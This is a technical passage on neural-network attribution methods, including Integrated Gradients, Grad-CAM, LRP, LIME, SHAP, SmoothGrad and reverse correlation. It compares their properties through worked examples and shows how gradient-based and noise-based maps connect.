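Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. They conceded that the speckle in the plain gradient might accurately describe what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

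### Dividing up the output

In a weighted sum, such as the earlier investment example, each feature accounts for $w_i x_i$ of the output. Gradient times input carries this over to networks by putting the derivative in place of the weight:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

At $(2, 1)$, gradient times input gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ for the first feature and $1 \times 2 = 2$ for the second. The contributions add up to 4, but the output is only 2, because each feature gets credit for the whole product. Making both features 1% larger makes the output about 2% larger, and gradient times input adds up correctly only for functions that grow in proportion to their input. Weighted sums and ReLU networks do this if they have no constants, but most networks in use have constants in every layer.

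Integrated Gradients fixes the sum. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

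In the example, the point on the line at $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, and the gradient there is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The gradient's components average $\tfrac12$ and 1 over the line. Multiplying these averages by the distances 2 and 1 gives $(1, 1)$, which adds up to 2.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points. With a zero baseline and one point, at the input itself, Integrated Gradients is the same as gradient times input and gives $(2, 2)$. Twenty points give $(1.05, 1.05)$. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the correct total, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if the error is too large.

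The check works because the correct total is known. Completeness is the property that the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point along the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, and integrating that rate over the whole line gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. An attribution of 1 is one unit of the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore report shares of a network's score, which a plain gradient can't support. For a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a certain protein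 or enzyme, they reported that pairs of bonded atoms supplied 46% of the score for one molecule and all other pairs −3%.

Integrated Gradients also works when a score levels off. The function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, which would make $x$, the only feature, look irrelevant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full increase of 1 to $x$, because the line from 0 to 2 passes through the part where the function rises.

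The drawback is that the answer depends on the baseline. With $(2, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(0, 2)$ for the same function and input. Only the second feature differs between this baseline and the input, so it gets all of the attribution. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at $(1, 1)$ to argue that neither answer is an error. The answers differ because the first baseline has neither feature present, while the second already has the first feature at its input value.

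The straight-line path is also a choice. If the first feature moves from 0 to 2 before the second one starts, the output stays at 0 during that move, and the second feature gets all the credit, 2. The opposite order gives all the credit to the first feature. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. They drew on economics, where the same formula is used to divide the cost of a joint project among its users.

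### Regions instead of pixels

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail to show which regions of a photograph support a label. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose outputs form a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps. Each grid shows where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because its patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects and the grid still records where they are. Their procedure has four steps:

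1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$.
2. Compute the gradient of the raw score $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every map, and average it over the $Z$ cells of each map. This gives one weight per map, $\alpha_k = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Add up the maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero: $L_{ij} = \max\big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\big)$.
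4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

Suppose one map responds to fur and has a weight of 2 for "dog", while another responds to wheels and has a weight of −1. A cell where the fur map is 3 and the wheel map is 1 gets $6 - 1 = 5$. A cell where the fur map is 0 and the wheel map is 4 gets −4, which is set to 0. The results rank regions, but they are not shares of the score and need not add up to any fixed total.

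For the networks in the original paper, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224×224 image. That is too coarse to show whether a cat's stripes or its ears mattered, but the maps do change with the class. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture for both classes.

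Because step 2 averages the gradients, a pattern that raises the score in one cell and lowers it by the same amount in another gets a weight of zero and disappears from the map. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, hands the score back through the network in such a way that each layer's "relevance" adds up to the same total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by this conservation requirement and left room for many rules that meet it. The most familiar is the ε-rule, under which a unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i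 + b_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The $\alpha\beta$ rule multiplies positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative contributions by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$.

If a unit receives $+3$ from one input and $-1$ from another and has a relevance of 2 to redistribute, the ε-rule assigns them $3$ and $-1$. The αβ-rule assigns $4$ and $-2$ with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and $2$ and $0$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Each pair adds up to 2, so conservation alone doesn't determine which is right. Bach and colleagues made the same point with a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the sign of the final score, so it can't show that some features support the label while others count against it.

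Ancona and colleagues showed that in a ReLU network, the ε-rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input, because a ReLU's ratio of output to input equals its derivative whether or not the unit is active. The pixels' shares usually don't add up to the score because the constants $b_j$ absorb part of the relevance.

Researchers disagree about whether LRP depends on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it does, and give two networks with identical outputs for every input but different LRP attributions. Sarpong and Commey say that the standard rules avoid the problem in certain architectures. Both can be right, because LRP is a family of rules. Gradient times input depends only on the function, so the ε-rule does too wherever the two coincide. Rules that treat layers or signs differently may also depend on how the network computes the function.

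### Transformers

Much of the recent work on these methods concerns transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one by a list of numbers, called a token. Its attention layers update each token using a weighted sum of the tokens' "values". The network computes the weights from the tokens by comparing "queries" with "keys" and applying a softmax. The layer therefore multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, just as $f = x_1x_2$ multiplies two inputs.

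Let $x_1$ be the attention weight and $x_2$ the value. (A real attention weight can't exceed 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) Gradient times input then gives attributions that total 4 for an output of 2. One fix is to hold the attention weight constant at 2, as computed for this input. The function becomes $2x_2$, and the value is assigned the whole output of 2. The total is now correct, but the explanation leaves out why the network attended to that token.

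*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) sorts the existing methods along these lines. DAVE (2026) freezes the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics. LayerNorm rescales each token by its own mean and spread, which also disrupts conservation. DAVE then averages over transformed copies of the image to remove a grid pattern that the patches leave in the map. AttnLRP (2024) also sends relevance back through the softmax and the comparison of queries with keys, so the tokens that shaped the attention pattern receive some of it.

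The 2026 paper proposes describing the backward pass as a game. Two players move back through the network from the output, and the turn passes to the other player at each negative weight. A pixel's attribution is the weight that arrives there on one player's turns minus the weight that arrives on the other's. One version of the game reproduces the gradient, and another reproduces the αβ-rule. Changing how the players behave, for instance by making them avoid units whose value is sensitive to input noise, produces new methods. On a standard vision transformer, one of these placed its attributions on the object better than every competitor. On the same measure, sending an ordinary gradient through the attention block scored 0.624 and the frozen version scored 0.711. This measure assumes that the network relies on the object, so a correct map would score badly if the network relied on the background.

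Attention weights look like a ready-made map, but they are incomplete because information also reaches the output by other routes. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction.

### Methods that only query the model

Occlusion works with black-box access, as long as the model returns scores. The experimenter covers part of the input, runs the model again and records the drop:

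$$R_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with part } p \text{ replaced})$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used occlusion by covering parts of the image with a grey patch. On $f = x_1x_2$, setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, so occlusion gives $(2, 2)$ and double counts just as gradient times input does.

Occlusion can also understate a feature's importance. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, consider a model that outputs the larger of two features, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 1)$. Removing either feature leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives $(0, 0)$, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero. In their terms, each feature is sufficient for the output but not necessary, whereas in the product each is necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, if a photograph contains two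 dogs, covering one at a time could suggest that neither matters. The size of the patch is therefore important, and Ancona and colleagues found that the map settled on the main object only when the patches were large. Occlusion is also slow. Covering the pixels of a digit one by one takes 784 runs, and Ancona and colleagues mention more elaborate versions that need hours for one image.

LIME, from 2016, removes features in random combinations and fits a simple model to the results. For images, the features are usually patches of similar colour instead of pixels. In the version most relevant here, the procedure is to draw many masks $z$ (1 for a feature that stays, 0 for one that goes), run the classifier on each masked input $x_z$, and find the weighted sum $g$ that best predicts the scores:

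$$\min_g \;\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(S_c(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for masks that leave the input nearly intact, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of features in $g$ small. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

With two features there are only four masks. At $(2, 1)$, $f$ outputs 2 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If all masks count equally and there is no penalty, the best-fitting coefficients are $(1, 1)$. If the weights are 1 for the intact input, ½ for each input with one feature missing and ¼ for the empty one, they are $(\tfrac43, \tfrac43)$. A LIME coefficient measures how much a feature's presence raises the score in the best linear summary. Which summary is best depends on the weighting $\pi$, so the coefficients can change even when the classifier and input stay the same.

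The game-theory rule that SHAP uses is the Shapley value. The features join one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. The Shapley value is the average over all orders. In the example, if $x_1$ joins first, the output stays at 0, and it rises to 2 when $x_2$ arrives. In the other order, $x_1$ gets the 2. The average is $(1, 1)$. For $d$ features, with $v(S)$ as the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the formula is

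$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$ in a random order. The changes along any one order add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, so Shapley values satisfy completeness.

The formula needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is about a million for 20 features. KernelSHAP runs LIME's regression without the penalty and with a particular set of weights. With these weights, the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every mask, but in practice KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the masks to reduce computation. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly.

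Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on $x_1x_2$, but not in general. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, because the output is zero unless both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Shapley values also cannot distinguish a classifier that needs both features from one that needs only one of them. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, they are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for both $x_1x_2$ and $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Occlusion does distinguish these functions, giving $(1, 1)$ for the first and $(0, 0)$ for the second.

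### Which methods are complete or linear

Linearity is the other property people often want from an attribution method. If a score is a weighted sum of two others, $a f + b g$, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs. Sarpong and Commey tabulate these and other properties for more than 20 methods. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove linearity for SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. The table combines their results with the worked example.

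| Method | $x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$ | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $(1, 2)$ | no | yes, if signed |
| SmoothGrad | $(1, 2)$ | no | yes, if signed |
| Gradient times input | $(2, 2)$ | only in special cases | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | $(1, 1)$ | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | needs feature maps | no | only before negative totals become zero |
| LRP | depends on the network | yes, apart from constants and $\epsilon$ | depends on the rule |
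| Occlusion | $(2, 2)$ | no | yes |
| LIME | $(1, 1)$ or $(\tfrac43, \tfrac43)$ | not in general | yes, without a penalty |
| SHAP (exact) | $(1, 1)$ | yes | yes |

Completeness and linearity don't guarantee that a map is faithful, which has to be tested separately, and impossibility theorems limit what methods with both properties can reveal. Linearity is still useful for comparing two classes. To explain why the network classified the scrawled digit as a 7 and not a 1, we can attribute the difference between the two scores. With a linear method, the map for this difference is the map for "7" minus the map for "1", so any part of the stroke that supports both equally cancels out.

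### What the user has to choose

The first choice is the score. Many programs will differentiate the softmax probability as readily as the raw score, but the two maps can differ a lot. The derivative of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

A pixel can therefore stand out because it lowers the score of another class. When the network is nearly certain, with $P_c$ close to 1, the bracket is close to zero, so the whole map is faint even if the pixels strongly affect the raw score.

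Choosing a baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros for a word. But for white digits on black paper, a black baseline makes $x_i - x'_i$ zero at every background pixel, so none of them can receive credit, including those in the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Likewise, if a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will show nothing on the ball. Sarpong and Commey say that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images, and prefer a blurred copy or the average image. These are better when darkness carries information, but they can also deny credit to relevant pixels. For example, the middle of a large, even patch looks the same after blurring, so it gets no credit. Another option is to average over many baselines drawn from the training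 data. According to Sarpong and Commey, an earlier comparison of a zero baseline with an average one found cases where the attributions of most features changed sign.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have the same problem, because they must fill in values for absent features. The simplest method takes values from a baseline or from other examples, regardless of the remaining features. In a loan application, this can produce a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years, and it is unclear what the model's output for such a person means. The alternative is to use only values that are plausible given the remaining features. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data, with an average of zero. At $(1, 1)$, the first method gives Shapley values of $(1, 0)$, while the second gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ because knowing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$. The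 second method may suit someone who wants to know which measurements carry the information, but it would mislead someone checking what the model uses, because it gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

Display choices also affect how a map looks. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, probably because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. For digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping. It was also informative in a network that graded diabetic eye disease, where Sundararajan and colleagues saw positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them. Taking absolute values would have merged the two. A few extreme pixels can also make the rest of a map look black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped values at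 the 99th percentile. Multiplying the gradient by the image makes a map look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

With so many settings, two maps of the same decision can differ even when both are calculated correctly, so Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report. Some concern the question being asked, namely the model and the exact output, the features and how the map displays them, and the baseline. Others concern the calculation, such as how absent features were filled in, the path or sampling scheme, the properties the method satisfies, and the number of steps or samples. The rest are evidence, namely a check that the map depends on the trained model, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that apply. For the scrawled seven,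 the first part of such a report could be one line: Integrated Gradients of $S_7 - S_1$ for single pixels, mid-grey baseline, straight path, 100 steps, signed values capped at the 99th percentile.

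## When do the two families give the same answer?

A gradient and a classification image can be two estimates of the same numbers if the noise used to make the classification image is Gaussian. This is so even though the gradient comes from calculations inside the network and the classification image comes from the network's responses to the noise.

### The shared formula

Agarwal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, with a simplified LIME that they call C-LIME. Where LIME removes features, C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to them. It also counts every copy equally and fits its weighted sum to the scores without a penalty. Their Theorem 1 gives the same expected result for both methods:

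$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal N(x, \Sigma)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier score, $a$ is a noisy copy of the input $x$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Each entry of $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ measures how strongly one feature and the score vary together. With white noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$.

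For C-LIME, the theorem's formula is the ordinary regression formula for many features. With one feature, it gives the slope of the best-fit line, which is the covariance of the feature and the output divided by the variance of the feature.

For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma. Take one feature and noise $\varepsilon$ with the normal density $\varphi(\varepsilon)$, whose derivative is $-(\varepsilon/\sigma^2)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the score to the density:

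$$\mathbb E[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = \int f'(x+\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = -\int f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varphi'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{\mathbb E[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is SmoothGrad, and the right side contains no derivative of $f$. For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ and $x = 3$. On the left, the slope at a noisy copy of $x$ is $2(3+\varepsilon)$, which averages 6. On the right, $\varepsilon(3+\varepsilon)^2 = 9\varepsilon + 6\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^3$ averages $6\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ also gives 6.

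Neuroscientists were already using the right-hand side. If the noise has a mean of zero, the whitened spike-triggered average for stimuli $s$ and spike counts $f$ is

$$\Sigma^{-1}a_{\text{spike}} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(s, f)}{\mathbb E[f]}$$

This is the formula of Theorem 1 divided by the average response, which changes the scale of the picture but not its pattern. *Maximally informative dimensions*, a paper on neural responses to natural signals, gives the same whitening correction for Gaussian stimuli. Borji and Lin also point out that the whitened average is equivalent to a least-squares regression of responses on stimuli. C-LIME is therefore reverse correlation with an ordinary input as the base image, although Agarwal and colleagues cite no work on reverse correlation.

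The regression view also suggests a way to reduce the random error that whitening amplifies. Agarwal and colleagues show that adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights to C-LIME changes the result to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. Adding $\lambda$ prevents division by a tiny variance, but it also shrinks the weights.

Tests of the theorem used small networks that classified simulated points, companies at risk of bankruptcy and visits to a shopping website. The two explanations nearly matched after about 100 noisy copies. But none of these networks had more than 15 input features, so we cannot infer from them how many copies an image classifier would need.

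### From scores to labels

Reverse correlation often has only labels to work with. Let $r$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", let $p$ be the proportion of "yes" answers, and let $\bar n_1$ and $\bar n_0$ be the average noise for each answer. The noise averages zero overall, so $p\,\bar n_1 + (1-p)\,\bar n_0 = 0$. The covariance of noise and answer is $p\,\bar n_1$. Solving for the difference between the averages gives the classification image:

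$$C = \bar n_1 - \bar n_0 = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(n, r)}{p(1-p)}$$

SmoothGrad applied to the label is zero, so it is not the same as $C$. The label is constant on either side of the decision boundary and jumps at the boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and averages to zero. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) states that this use of Stein's lemma requires $f$ to be smooth and differentiable. The lemma still holds for a ReLU network's score, which is continuous despite its kinks, but the label's jump invalidates the integration by parts that the lemma relies on.

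Agarwal and colleagues state Theorem 1 for any function, and their version of the lemma requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A function that outputs only a class label meets both conditions but is a counterexample to the theorem as worded, because C-LIME would fit a sloping line to the labels while SmoothGrad would return zero.

The solution is to average first and differentiate afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets the answer "yes". This probability changes smoothly with $x$ even though each answer is all or nothing, and

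$$\nabla p(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(n, r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{\Sigma\,\nabla p(x)}{p(x)\,(1-p(x))}$$

Suppose a one-pixel classifier outputs "yes" above a brightness of 1, the base image has a brightness of 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of the noisy copies are labeled "yes". The label's slope is zero at practically all of them, but $p(x)$ has a slope of 2.4 at the base image, and the classification image is 0.18. The formula also reproduces the earlier result of $(1.28, 0.96)$ for the template $(0.8, 0.6)$ with a threshold at zero, where $\nabla p$ is 0.40 times the template and $p(1-p)$ is ¼.

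### Where the noise is centred

If a classifier has just one template $w$, its output is $g(w \cdot x)$ and its gradient is always a multiple of $w$. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a whitened classification image therefore all have the same pattern up to scale, except where they are zero. A deep network's gradient changes direction from image to image, so the result can also depend on where the experimenter adds the noise.

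For $f = x_1x_2$, averaging the gradient over noise around $(2, 1)$ gave $(1, 2)$, the same as the gradient at that point. Noise around $(0, 0)$ gives an average gradient of $(0, 0)$, because each feature is negative as often as positive and its sign determines the direction of the other's effect. An experimenter who showed the network only noise would therefore find no template, although both features matter. Borji and Lin's million noise images had no digit beneath them, so their experiment measured the network's behaviour around a blank image, while a saliency map describes its behaviour around a particular photograph.

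Second derivatives can recover what the average misses. *SmoothHess* (2023) extends SmoothGrad to the average second derivatives, which describe how pairs of features act together, and estimates them with a second-order version of Stein's lemma. For $x_1x_2$, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, including around $(0, 0)$. Reverse correlation can obtain it from responses alone:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\right] = \frac{\mathbb E[n_1 n_2\, f(x+n)]}{\sigma^4}$$

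The products $n_1n_2$, weighted by the response, are also the entries of the spike-triggered covariance matrix, apart from the correction for the mean. The two families therefore correspond beyond the first derivative too.

Borji and Lin also blended a digit $s$ with noise $n$, using the formula $\gamma s + (1-\gamma)n$. Increasing $\gamma$ strengthens the digit and weakens the noise at the same time, so either could be the reason for a change in the classification image.

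### How strong the noise is

The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ is a straight line with a fine ripple on it. Its slope at 0 is 11, but most of that comes from the ripple. Averaged over Gaussian noise, the slope is

$$\mathbb E[f'(\varepsilon)] = 1 + 10\,e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$$

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope at 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 |

The right slope depends on how much someone intends to change $x$. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.001 raises $f$ by 0.011, as the slope of 11 predicts. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 raises $f$ by about 0.47, which is close to the 0.5 predicted by a slope of 1 and far from the 5.5 predicted by a slope of 11. A slope of 7.1 predicts both changes poorly.

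*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes the effect of the noise using higher derivatives. For the ripple with $\sigma = 0.01$, such a series begins $11 - 5 + 1.25 - 0.21$ and converges to 7.1. This description does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, because they consist of linear pieces on which all higher derivatives are zero. SmoothGrad differs from the plain gradient in these networks because some noisy copies of the input fall on other pieces.

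*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) explains that stronger noise also makes maps more stable, as part of a trade-off between stability and fidelity. If the score never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance, the gradient of the smoothed score cannot change faster than $L/\sigma$ per unit, so doubling the noise halves this limit. (Agarwal and colleagues give a limit half as large, which is too low. For $f(x) = |x|$, whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, the SmoothGrad value changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero.) Two similar images may thus get similar maps because the noise was strong, even if the network treats the images quite differently.

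### Scores, labels and the number of queries

Scores and labels can give different maps even with the same centre and the same noise. Suppose the score for "7" minus the score for "1" is $x_1 e^{x_2}$, where both features can be negative. The second feature makes the difference larger or smaller but never changes its sign. At $(1, 0)$, SmoothGrad of the score difference gives the two features equal values. A classification image from the labels gives the second feature zero, because the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. Someone who wants to know what would change the label needs the classification image, and a map of the score difference could mislead them.

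The two families also differ in how many samples they need. Each backward pass gives SmoothGrad a derivative for every pixel, but each query to a black box gives one score or one label. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of noisy copies sufficient for a given accuracy grows with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d \ln d$ for C-LIME, where $d$ is the number of features. With a 5% risk of missing the target accuracy and everything else equal, going from the 784 pixels of a digit to the 150,528 features of a 224×224 colour image raises the first bound by about half and makes the second roughly 300 times as large.

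These are worst-case guarantees, and a clever analysis can do much better in easy cases. If the score is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, regression finds all 784 weights and the constant from 785 generic probes by solving 785 equations. Averaging the noise weighted by the score would take about 7,000 probes to reach three standard errors per pixel. The two procedures agree with enough probes, but regression also corrects for chance correlations between the pixels of the probes.

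Weak noise is a good choice when the classifier returns scores. In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed sooner with a noise variance of 0.01 than with 1. When the classifier returns only labels, weak noise can make the experiment useless. If the decision boundary is three standard deviations of the noise away from the base image, only about one probe in 740 gets the other label, and at six standard deviations only about one in a billion does. The experimenter must then use stronger noise or start from an ambiguous image. Both save queries, but neither explains the network's behaviour close to the original image.

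### RISE and Bubbles

The two families also meet in methods that hide parts of an image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a saliency map for classifiers that return scores but do not reveal their gradients. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin for each cell.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. This gives a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1.
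3. Multiply the image $I$ by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the network's probability $f$ for the class in question.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, add up the masks weighted by these probabilities, and divide by what the masks alone would add up to on average.

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M_i]}\sum_{t=1}^{N} f(I \circ M_t)\,M_{t,i}$$

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They chose coarse masks because hiding pixels independently can change a network's output unpredictably, and because there are too many possible pixel masks to sample well.

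If the masks contained only zeros and ones, $S_i$ would be the average probability over all masks that leave pixel $i$ visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, this gives $(1, 1)$. However, a third feature that the function ignores would get 0.5, which is the average output over all the masks. The reason becomes clear when we rewrite the formula:

$$S_i = \mathbb E[f] + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f, M_i)}{\mathbb E[M_i]}$$

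RISE thus computes a covariance between random variations and responses, plus a constant. A pixel is relevant if its value differs from that constant, so a value of zero does not mean the pixel is irrelevant.

Bubbles uses nearly the same formula, but with right and wrong answers in place of the network's probabilities. In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001), 45 students judged partly hidden faces. One group named the person, another judged whether the face was male or female, and a third judged whether it had an expression.

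| | Bubbles, as Bonnar and colleagues used it | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 20 pictures of 10 faces | one image at a time |
| Masks | soft round holes at random places, at five levels of detail | coarse random grid, smoothly enlarged |
| Visible part | adjusted to keep answers 75% correct | about half of the image |
| Response | right or wrong | probability of one class |
| Divisor | sum of the masks shown | expected sum of the masks |
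| Value of an irrelevant place | 0.75 | average probability |
| Trials | 500 analysed per person | 4,000 or 8,000 per image |

Adjusting the number of holes to keep accuracy at 75% is a useful precaution that RISE lacks. On average, people needed 33 holes to name a face but only 15 to notice an expression. With too many holes they would always be right, and the map would be the same everywhere. The same problem can arise with a network that stays nearly certain of the class when half the image is hidden. If the network almost always fails to recognize the object, the map depends on the few masks that happen to reveal enough of it. Petsiuk and colleagues found that some of their maps were noisy, especially with objects of varying sizes, and attributed this to the limited number of masks.

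RISE shares the limitation that Murray and Gold found in Bubbles. If the score is a weighted sum, the formula becomes

$$S_i = \mathbb E[f] + \frac{1}{\mathbb E[M_i]}\sum_j \mathrm{cov}(M_i, M_j)\,w_j x_j$$

Neighbouring parts of a mask tend to be open or closed together, so the sum is a blurred copy of $w_j x_j$, which is gradient times input. Like a method with a black baseline, RISE would give no credit to the gaps that distinguish a white 3 from an 8, although the blur might spread some credit into them from nearby strokes. Additive noise would reveal the weights of the pixels in those gaps.

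Petsiuk and colleagues list 33 references, including LIME and the grey-patch experiments of Zeiler and Fergus, but not Bubbles or anything else by Gosselin or Schyns. They probably reinvented the method, though the missing citation doesn't prove it. They also do not discuss the objections that vision researchers had raised against Bubbles 14 years earlier.

### Explanations as local approximations

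Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended the comparison to eight methods. In their account, each method replaces the classifier $f$ with a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum, that imitates it on varied versions of the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

The random variation $\xi$ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$. The methods differ in both respects.

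| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | vanishingly small Gaussian noise | gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | gradient |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | score |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | gradient |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradient |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | features removed, with different weights for the masks | score |

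Han and colleagues do not include reverse correlation, but by Theorem 1 its whitened form belongs in the same row as C-LIME, differing only in scale. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the scheme.

Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any model of the simple kind can achieve over all inputs. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem states that every explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, has a loss of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. This is because the explanation is itself a model of the simple kind, so its loss must be at least $d$ at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood that contains that input.

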